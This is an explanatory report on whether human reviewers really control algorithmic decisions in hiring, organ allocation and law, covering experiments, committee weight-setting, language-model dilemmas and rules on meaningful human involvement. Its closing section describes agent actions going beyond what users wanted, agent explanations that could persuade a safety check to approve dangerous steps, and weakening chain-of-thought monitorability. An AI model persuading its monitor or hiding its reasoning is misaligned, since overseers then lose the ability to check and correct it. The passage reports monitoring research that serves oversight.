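In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) studied how reviewers choose when they can see every candidate and only the order changes. They showed 1,079 online workers lists of ten people from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with the women mostly near the bottom. Participants chose four people in order of preference.

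Some participants saw the website's own order, and some saw a random order. Others saw a "fair" order, which moved women up so that their share near the top was closer to their share of TaskRabbit's workers. The table shows how often participants' first choice was a woman.

| Job | Website's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with moving house | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
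| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so nobody had to scroll to find the women. The order still influenced participants, perhaps because the researchers had told them that an algorithm ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to do the job well. The effect was much smaller across all four choices, where the fair order raised women's share by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Order therefore matters most when only one person can be chosen, as with a donated liver.

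The fair order helped women most when their records resembled the men's, and less when the men had completed many more jobs. In one set of profiles, women had the stronger records, and participants chose them often regardless of the order.

Some participants applied ideas of fairness that weren't in any of the rankings. A few deliberately chose from the bottom to "give inexperienced candidates a chance", and others favoured men for one job and made up for it in the next. They disagreed with the ranking on values, and could act on that disagreement because they could see the full list.

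A later study of real recruiters somewhat supports the idea that attention matters. Kaya and Bogers studied Danish recruiters searching a CV database without recommendations, and found that women were less under-represented among the people recruiters contacted than among those whose profiles they only saw or opened. The recruiters had usually looked most closely at the people they contacted. But the study observed recruiters' ordinary work, so it can't show that closer reading caused the improvement.

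### Which changes to the review make a difference?

Institutions that worry about rubber-stamping can change the algorithm, what reviewers see on screen, or the reviewers' task. The changes tested in these experiments had very different effects.

| Change | Effect on following the machine | Effect on the decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, with its quality disclosed | Less automatic acceptance | More accurate than with better AI | Dell'Acqua |
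| Random order in place of the website's | Women's share of first choices up 4 to 12 points | No agreed right answer | Sühr and colleagues |
| Fair order in place of the website's | Women's share of first choices up 7 to 17 points | No agreed right answer | Sühr and colleagues |
| Extra work for each correction | More acceptance of wrong suggestions | More errors missed | Beck and colleagues |
| Bonus for accuracy | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | Beck and colleagues |
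| Implicit association test first | No demonstrated effect | Possible shift away from stereotypes | Wilson and colleagues |
| Fair AI in place of generic AI | No difference | Less gender bias, no better at picking performers | Gaudeul and colleagues |

**Requiring reasons.** Offices that ask for reasons only when staff reject a recommendation may discourage them from rejecting bad ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's as wrong let more errors through than those who didn't. Writing a justification is a different kind of work, but a busy reviewer can also avoid it by agreeing. The experiment didn't test whether asking for reasons for acceptances too would help.

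The random order is the closest test of hiding the ranking, and it shows that position alone can sway a first choice. But participants thought the order meant something. If they had known it was random, they might have read the profiles more carefully or simply picked the person with the most completed jobs.

If a reviewer records her choice before she sees the score, an auditor can tell in every case whether she agreed with the score or deferred to it. That would be useful even if it changed no decisions. The evidence that it also makes reviewers more independent is indirect. Wilson and colleagues' participants all did a round without AI first, but this didn't protect them from biased advice about other applicants later. In the European experiment, the professionals stated their priorities in advance, and those priorities still influenced their choices. But everyone did this, so the researchers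 couldn't measure whether it helped.

**Showing uncertainty.** Dell'Acqua's recruiters checked more when they knew their AI was weaker, but the AI really was weaker, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the AI's mistakes. Having the machine propose a set of answers has improved decisions on some tasks, but it wouldn't help a reviewer whose preferred option is outside the set.

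Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, who found that people anchor more on an AI's suggestion when they have less time. Giving reviewers more time should therefore reduce deference, but only if they use it. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study could decide how long to spend on each CV, and those with better AI spent less.

Two of these changes have the best evidence for both reducing deference and improving decisions. One is to make correcting the machine no more work than accepting its answer. The other is to pair people with weaker AI and tell them it is weaker, but few hospitals or employers will choose worse software. They could try to keep reviewers just as alert by occasionally inserting known errors for them to find, but none of these experiments tested that method.

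### Disagreement about values

Most of these experiments have a standard for judging whether a reviewer was right to follow or depart from the machine's recommendation. Researchers can check whether the greenhouse gas figure is correct or whether the applicant did well on the maths test. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the applicants were equally qualified, so a strong preference for one race was a sign of bias.

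A surgeon who thinks a liver score should count a whole lifetime instead of five years isn't correcting an error of this kind. The Wisconsin trial touches on such disagreements because the judge was more lenient than the recommendations, but the researchers didn't ask whether the judge valued liberty more or just expected less crime. The European experiment comes closer to separating these motives because it recorded preferences in advance. But the researchers paid people to find the best performers, so a professional who preferred women might have been expressing a value or predicting better performance.

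A direct test could use the same two ways of ranking liver patients. Researchers would first ask each participant whether to count the years of life gained within five years or over a lifetime. They would then show everyone both figures for each patient and randomly vary which figure set the order of the list. Suppose people who favour lifetime gain choose by it in 80% of cases when the list is in that order, but in only 50% when the list follows the five-year figure. The five-year ranking would then have led them to choose against their own values in 30 more cases out of 100, even though they had the facts they needed to follow those values.

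The test works only if participants' views about who should come first are stable enough to state before they see any patients. If they made up their first answer on the spot, the result would mean little.

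## Surveys and interviews: whether people's values can be stated in advance

Some researchers, and OPTN itself, have asked people about their values before any particular patient needs an organ, so that designers can write the answers into the score. The public, or at least those who answered, would then have rule-level control, and a reviewer who followed the ranking would be carrying out their wishes. This works only if people's values are settled enough to write down.

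### Turning choices into weights

Few people can say what percentage weight a patient's age should have, so researchers usually describe two patients and ask which one should get the organ. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used this method for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

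The researchers first asked 100 online workers which patient characteristics should count. The most common answers were age (which the instructions had given as an example), health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers then used two values for each characteristic: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day (both before diagnosis), and skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and another 289 workers judged every pair.

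The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a score p for each patient:

Chance that people choose patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices, with the favourite set at 1.

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 0.070 |
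| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 0.003 |

By these scores, 60% of people would choose the healthy young heavy drinker over the healthy older light drinker (0.103 divided by 0.173). The other 40% would choose the older patient, but a ranking puts the younger one first every time. The scores also measure how widely people agree, not how strongly they feel. As Freedman and colleagues point out, the gap between 1 and 0.236 doesn't mean that saving the first patient matters four times as much.

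They therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score. In five-year simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But when the scores were used, the healthy young light drinkers matched nearly twice as often as the patients at the bottom of the table. Most of the change was among patients whose blood type made them hard to match. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, so for breaking ties, a survey only has to put patients in the right order.

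Even the order in which patients rank can depend on how their scores are calculated. A second version, which builds each score from separate values for age, drinking and health, ranks the healthy young heavy drinker above the young light drinker with past cancer, although participants preferred the light drinker. This may be an error in the published table, but an exchange that copied the second version's scores would rank these two patients in the opposite order from the one the public chose.

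Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights on real patients. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, with expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer.

### How OPTN asked the transplant community

In a composite score, the size of each weight matters as well as the order. OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process to set the weights. Participants compare two goals at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A computer then calculates the weights that best fit all the answers.

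Suppose someone says that urgency and survival after transplant matter equally, that urgency matters six times as much as a short journey, and that survival matters twice as much as a short journey. These answers conflict, because if urgency and survival matter equally, each should outweigh a short journey by the same ratio. The usual calculation gives compromise weights of 52% for urgency, 36% for survival and 12% for the journey, so urgency counts 1.4 times as much as survival even though the person said they were equal.

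Members of the lung committee had a similar experience. According to OPTN's summary of their meeting on 23 October 2020, some had tried to weight urgency and survival equally, but the combined result gave urgency 2.2 times the weight of survival. The old lung score, which they wanted to move away from, had used a ratio of 2.0.

The committee had already asked the wider transplant community to do the exercise. OPTN (2020) counted nearly 200 participants, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals, 31% were patients (including relatives and donors) and 5% were from the general public or "other". Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff argued that informed participants mattered more than a large sample.

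| Weight | Old lung rules | Community | Committee at first | Committee after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Urgency, as a share of urgency plus survival | 67% | 56% or less in every group | 75% | 69% |

Between its two attempts, the committee debated the pairs one by one. A member who wasn't a clinician had favoured efficiency over patients who are biologically hard to match, but came to appreciate the case for those patients after colleagues explained it. But when the new weights appeared, another member doubted that the committee really wanted to give efficiency only 6%. Staff calculated that this weight would mean flying lungs across the country for a 15-point advantage on the old lung score. They also noted that a 31% weight for being under 18 would put a child 5,000 nautical miles away ahead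 of an adult in the donor's own hospital.

According to OPTN's summary of the November meeting, the committee sent its weights for simulation along with four alternatives, one of which gave distance a weight of 40%. The weights it finally adopted gave only 20 points out of 100 for being under 18. The discussion had started from the survey answers, and the members changed the weights after seeing the effects they would have.

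In 2026, after experience with the composite score, OPTN's board took emergency action to adjust the lung weights again. HRSA (2026), which requested public comment by 3 July, says the change will make placement more efficient and shorten the distance lungs travel. It explains that out-of-sequence placement of lungs had increased since the score began. The community had given efficiency a low weight in 2020, before anyone had worked under such a rule. Patients had less influence over the revision. In a February letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that patients had no date for the change and raised concerns about how decision-makers had considered the lung committee's unanimous recommendations.

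The kidney exercise in early 2022 had 431 participants. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* that 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% were from the general public or "other". Larkin warns that this was "not a public opinion survey". To correct the imbalance, one version of the results gives six groups equal weight, so about four members of the public count as much as 280 hospital professionals. Participants gave the highest priority to patients who could no longer have dialysis and the lowest to those who lived near the donor. Four days after the exercise opened, staff reworded the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the alternative was very far away, so early participants had answered a slightly different question.

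*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2023) describes how the kidney committee then used simulations to compare sets of weights. The work stalled after HRSA directed OPTN to pause it. Here, stating values in advance would have moved control from individual reviewers to a group made up largely of people in their profession.

### What happens when people explain their answers, or answer again

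Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Each imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules, chose between two patients in each of three pairs, and explained the choices. Four changed an opinion they had expressed. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their minds.

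Half of the participants reasoned in ways that a fixed weight can't represent. After learning that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. A score that gives equal points for every year would rank a patient who had waited three years above one who had waited one, a difference these participants would ignore. Designers can fix part of this with a curved scale, like the one OPTN's lung committee chose for urgency, which makes a day count for more when a patient has few left. But people also differ about where the thresholds belong. Some interviewees treated any number of dependants alike, some counted only young children and others thought dependants irrelevant, so averaging their views could produce a rule that none of them holds.

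People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some interviewees marked down a heavy drinker because he might damage the new kidney, and others because they held him responsible for his illness. If he had stopped drinking for good, only the second objection would remain. A model trained only on their choices couldn't distinguish between these reasons.

Two of the pairs came from an earlier study by Boerstler and others. Keswani and colleagues report that many people in that study changed their answers when they saw the same pair at another time, and did so more often with pairs they found difficult.

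Other evidence suggests that this wavering has limits. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used data from people who made about 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six pairs repeated in every session. Their models predicted between 86% and 92% of choices, and one model for the whole group was nearly as accurate as a separate model for each person. Adding a measure of each participant's consistency changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, sometimes for the worse. The researchers had excluded anyone with fewer than 300 answers, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than most. Still, the two studies are compatible if people answer most pairs predictably and waver on the hard ones, which are the pairs where a committee most needs guidance.

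People with firm values may still change an answer when they learn more. The lung committee member, for example, had a better-informed view after learning why some patients are hard to match. A survey would miss this kind of change unless it asked again after discussion.

### The same problem at the bedside

If people's stated values are unstable, the reviewer's may be too, so leaving the decision to a reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. These studies mostly tested members of the public, and surgeons may hold more stable views on medical questions. But surgical training doesn't settle whether a patient's dependants should count in the decision.

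Suppose a reviewer would choose patient A from a difficult pair on seven days out of ten. If she saw the same pair on two days, she would make different choices 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In a survey of several hundred people like her, a majority would almost certainly choose A, and a rule based on that result would treat both cases alike. If similar patients deserve similar treatment, this instability is therefore a stronger objection to deciding case by case than to deciding by rule.

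The rule has a different weakness. It chooses A every time, which hides how close the decision was. A reviewer who hesitates can order another test or ask a colleague, which a participant in an online survey can't do. Designers could keep some of this benefit by sending a person the pairs on which the public was almost evenly split. That person's answer would still depend partly on chance, so an open lottery might be more honest for some pairs.

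Unstable values also make deference harder to measure. If a reviewer states her values on Monday and chooses against them on Friday after seeing a score, she may have deferred to the score, or she may have changed her mind anyway. Researchers need to ask some people twice without showing them a score to find out how much their answers change without one.

### Language models and kidney dilemmas

Designers might ask a language model for its judgment instead of surveying people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same dilemmas that earlier researchers had given to people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may answer differently.

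On the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' survey, every model agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients but differed from them about those in the middle. People generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions. The Bradley–Terry scores imply that about two in three would choose a healthy 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In other tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people chose. On pairs known to divide people, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time.

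The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In one set of 14 pairs, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers over 60 runs. This comparison is limited because it sets disagreement among many people against repeated answers from one system, and a single person might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one system repeatedly. In that case, the minority's view would almost never decide who got a kidney.

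Their test of indecision is more convincing. When they offered a coin flip as an option, people used it across nearly all the pairs, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Further training helped somewhat. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next ten. When flipping a coin was an option, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as that of much simpler statistical methods. The trained models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

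False decisiveness could matter more to a reviewer than a wrong priority. If she sees a firm recommendation on a pair that divides the public, she has no warning that her own values might reasonably decide the case.

### What recruiters say about their own control

Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 17 wanted AI to be used cautiously in kidney allocation, with substantial human oversight. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the overseers can tell how much control they have.

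Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. Nearly all felt they made the hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Yet many described AI writing the job requirements, the interview questions and the rubric for marking candidates, then summarising the interviews. One said it was very uncommon for anybody to check the transcripts behind the summaries. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, and she moved them to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it.

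Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect". A recruiter who picks freely among the finalists has case-level control, but whoever writes the rubric has rule-level control, because they decide what counts as a good candidate. OPTN's committees argued for months over their weights. At one recruiter's company, by contrast, a team used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it, and only later found that its seventh item didn't belong and had distorted the ranking of candidates.

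Some recruiters kept more control. One didn't trust AI to screen applicants at all and ran her own searches. Others had stopped believing CVs polished by AI and relied on "vibe checks" and a sense of who would fit the company's culture. Those are human value judgments, but one recruiter admitted they leave a lot of room for bias.

The interviews can't show how far AI changed who got hired, because the researchers didn't observe any decisions. They messaged 560 people to find 19 of the participants, all of whom had to be AI users already. Experiments give better evidence about AI's influence, and also reason to doubt recruiters' confidence. Wilson and colleagues found that even advice participants rated as poor swayed them. But the European professionals often rejected the advice they were given, so a recruiter who says she ignores recommendations may well be right.

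A recruiter could still be marking candidates against a standard she didn't choose. Experiments that measure deference to a recommendation would miss this, because the AI influences her before it makes any recommendation. Surati and colleagues suggest asking recruiters to explain their own reasoning before they see the AI's output. If recruiters also drafted the rubric first, an employer could compare their draft with the AI's version and see which values the software had added or left out.

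## Court rulings and laws on what counts as real human review

Recruiters who feel in control of hiring may be mistaken, but their involvement can still change their employer's legal duties. Several laws set stricter rules for decisions that no human takes part in, which gives organisations a reason to add a human sign-off. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government innovation office, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and can also be a legal duty in itself.

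In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without human involvement. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators. Another company could avoid such a fine by having someone study each case, but it could also try paying someone to click "approve", so the law needs a way to tell the two apart.

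### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, which need safeguards, for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Article 22 still restricted automated decisions in October 2026.

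The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a human at the end. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency gave her her score and a rough explanation of how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

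If the CJEU had accepted this, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one, because it had made no decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU warned that treating the score as mere preparation could let organisations get around Article 22.

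The ruling doesn't define "strongly". According to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. If a lender refused 70% of applicants with low scores, the outcome would be much less clear.

Like an override rate, the test can't distinguish reviewers who agree with the score from reviewers who defer to it. This may not matter for explaining the score, since a rejected applicant has reason to want an explanation either way.

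Choosing what appears on a screen might also count as a decision. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) does not rule this out for online platforms' recommender systems, especially where the consequences could be serious. But that guidance protects the person viewing the list, while job applicants need protection as the people listed or left off.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

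Since 5 February 2026, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

The Act also made automated decisions easier to use lawfully. An organisation can now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it informs them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The change gives employers less reason to pretend that a human decided, but they can still avoid these four duties by showing that someone was meaningfully involved.

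The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the restrictions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approved every recommendation without opening a file would arguably meet that test, because she had the opportunity to reject them.

The UK regulator, the ICO, explains the ordinary test for real human review in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. She must consider the relevant facts before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement. In November 2026, the ICO (2026) still described its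 code of practice on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Under the ICO's guidance, setting a system's rules doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, because designers finish their work long before the system assesses anyone. By that standard, organ allocations would not be human decisions even though American transplant committees spent years debating the weights. Yet the ICO also holds that a computer applying a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision of its own. The distinction makes some sense, since a person who sets a simple rule can foresee whom it will exclude, while someone who sets 20 weights in a score usually can't.

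The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 to learn how human review works in practice. Most believed that their software only supported decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that they were using it to make decisions. Hiring managers often had access to every application but were unlikely to look at those with low scores. In one case study, a manager trained to review all the scores concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

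These employers volunteered, and ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that the exercise wasn't an audit, so it can't show how common the problem is across the economy. More evidence may come from the EU. CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*, a bulletin from the French regulator, reports that Europe's data protection authorities have chosen recruitment using AI for joint enforcement in 2027.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

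Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of "automation bias", and disregard, override or reverse its output. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk, and a tool that profiles applicants remains high-risk even if a human signs off on its output.

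Few laws mention automation bias. Naming it in law may encourage better training, but awareness alone may achieve little. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, warning professionals that an AI might discriminate didn't make them follow it less.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

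### New York City and California

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

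An employer can therefore avoid the audit by giving the score no more weight than any other factor. Outsiders can rarely check how much weight the score gets. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched for the required documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered.

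From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses to meet new duties on automated decisions, including notifying the people affected. These duties don't apply to a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The state's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, cover any system that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making" about a job, so they apply even if a human signs off on the result. Employers must keep the system's data for four years.

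### One recruiter and 400 applicants

Suppose hiring software scores 400 applicants and shows a recruiter the top ten. She reads those ten applications carefully and chooses whom to interview. The other 390 receive automatic rejections. The table shows how each test applies to this case, assuming the law covers the employer. No court has decided this case, so some answers are only the more likely reading.

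| Test | The ten she reads | The 390 she never sees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, wording alone | Human decision | Disputed: 390 automatic rejections, or one human choice |
| SCHUFA ruling | Human decision, unless she nearly always follows the score | Automated decision |
| UK Act, as the ICO reads it | Human decision | Automated decision |
| UK intelligence services' test, for comparison | Human decision | Human decision, if she could have opened the full list |
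| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversight duties apply | Oversight duties apply, but nobody has to read every application |
| New York City | Audit required only if the score outweighs or overrules other factors | Audit required, since the score alone excluded them |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Outside the rules | Covered |
| California employment rules | Covered | Covered |

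Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "the decision". If choosing whom to interview is one decision, a human made it, but if each of the 400 applications is a separate decision, software made 390 of them. The GDPR's preamble supports the second view, because it lists online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision. The ICO more explicitly expects meaningful human involvement for every candidate, including those with low scores.

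The recruiter would need 19.5 hours to read the other 390 applications at three minutes each, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. The ICO's *Key findings* reports this tension among employers who wanted to take their hiring outside the rules, especially when they were rejecting people. The alternative under UK law is to admit that the software rejects people and offer them the four safeguards. If 20 of the 390 then asked for a human review, those reviews would take an hour.

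Reading all 400 applications would satisfy the ICO, but it would give the recruiter control only over individual cases. Of these laws, New York's comes closest to requiring an examination of the rule itself. Its auditors compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, but they don't check whether the employer chose the right target.

The ICO's reasoning might also apply to organ allocation, since its guidance includes the allocation of medical treatment among the effects that can make a decision significant. A British surgeon who accepts a liver has reviewed the offer for one patient, but nobody reviews the patients ranked lower. If the ranking counts as an automated decision about those patients, they should be able to contest it, but liver patients have not been able to do so.

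### Who gets the blame

Ben Green argues that oversight requirements help to legitimise flawed systems and that they shift responsibility. An agency can cite the algorithm's accuracy when it buys the software, then blame the employee who had the final say when something goes wrong.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. The court said the score must not determine the sentence and required written warnings about its limits. The judge's discretion was therefore part of the reason the court accepted the score. The warnings also gave defendants something to cite.

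In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed, and the valve was stuck open. Operators who misread the situation took much of the blame for a problem that the panel's design had helped to cause.

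A reviewer who sees a score without the reasons behind it is in a similar position. But she isn't always legally liable. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not its staff, and the SCHUFA ruling placed duties on the company that produced the score. Elish's warning applies more strongly to professional blame, such as when an employer disciplines a recruiter for approving a discriminatory shortlist she had no time to check.

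Defenders of a duty to review can reply that it creates records, gives people grounds to complain and identifies someone who must answer. Complaints from 171 French drivers did lead to the Uber investigation, but the drivers relied on a rule against decisions *without* human involvement. The GDPR's special right to information about a decision's logic also applies only if the decision is automated. A genuine human sign-off can therefore take away some of the rights that would help an applicant challenge the score.

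Lawmakers could avoid this by granting rights to explanation and appeal whether or not a human took part. Records would still help expose sham reviews. An employer would struggle to call a recruiter's involvement meaningful if its log recorded her rejecting 390 people in ten minutes, or about one every second and a half.

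## Evidence from language models and AI agents

Britain's data protection regulator expects reviewers to understand the logic of the system they check. A surgeon can start to understand a transplant score by reading its published formula. A recruiter who asks a general language model to pick the best ten of 400 applications gets reasons for each choice, but nobody wrote a formula for her to read. The model learned from enormous amounts of text, and even its developer can't look up how much weight it gives a degree relative to five years' experience.

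Unlike a score, the model can also generate arguments for its ranking and write the options as well as rank them. Thousands of other employers may also be using the same model.

### Estimating weights that nobody wrote down

Outsiders can estimate a model's criteria from its choices, much as analysts calculated the weights implied by the old US lung rules. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels. They randomly varied each hotel's features and list position to measure how much each one affected the models' choices. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main test. If a model picked at random, each hotel would have a 20% chance of being chosen.

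| Feature | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 points |
| High price | −30.0 points |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 points |
| Large number of reviews | +8.3 points |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 points |
| Managers reply to reviews | +0.1 points |

Travellers also care most about rating and price, but the models gave the certificate more weight than people do. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, and far more in one model, although the order was random.

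The models also gave reasons for their choices. Baig and colleagues ranked features by how often each model named them and by how much they affected its choices. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The reasons would have given a traveller a rough idea of what mattered, but they didn't mention list position and cited the hotel's brand far more than its influence justified. Many of the models were small or already old, so the measured influence of each feature may not apply to current models, but the method would.

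Asking a model about its values in general terms can be even less informative. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models in mid-2024. When asked to rate their trust on a 100-point scale, the models rated human experts 5 to 31 points above algorithms on average. The researchers then showed them ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two. The algorithm was more accurate in half the trials and the expert in the other half, so a model that always bet correctly would have chosen the algorithm 50% of the time. When the task was predicting whether offenders would reoffend, the models chose it 70% of the time. A hospital that asked one of these models whether it trusted doctors could have got a reassuring answer, then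 found that the model favoured a risk score over a more accurate doctor.

In one respect, a language model gives the reviewer more control than a transplant score does. A recruiter can tell a model to ignore gaps in employment, whereas a surgeon can't change the UK liver score to count a whole lifetime. In the hotel test, the models gave price more weight when the travellers were a family on a budget. So whoever writes the request has some rule-level control, but needs to test whether the ranking follows the instructions.

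### Explanations that persuade the reviewer

A good explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it can also lead her to drop a correct objection. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites controlled trials in which language models were at least as good as people at changing others' stated positions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took this risk into account when it built an automated check for its programming agent, Claude Code. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it that the user had implicitly approved a dangerous step. When engineers included the explanations and the results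 of earlier steps, the check did worse on a test set of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. The set had only 52 actions, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations because the engineers added both kinds of text together.

Human reviewers usually see the recommendation and the reasons together. An employer could use Anthropic's precaution by having recruiters read the applications before they read the model's explanation of its recommendations.

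Reviewers can rely less than before on checking a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that improvements in initial training help models reason without writing the steps down.

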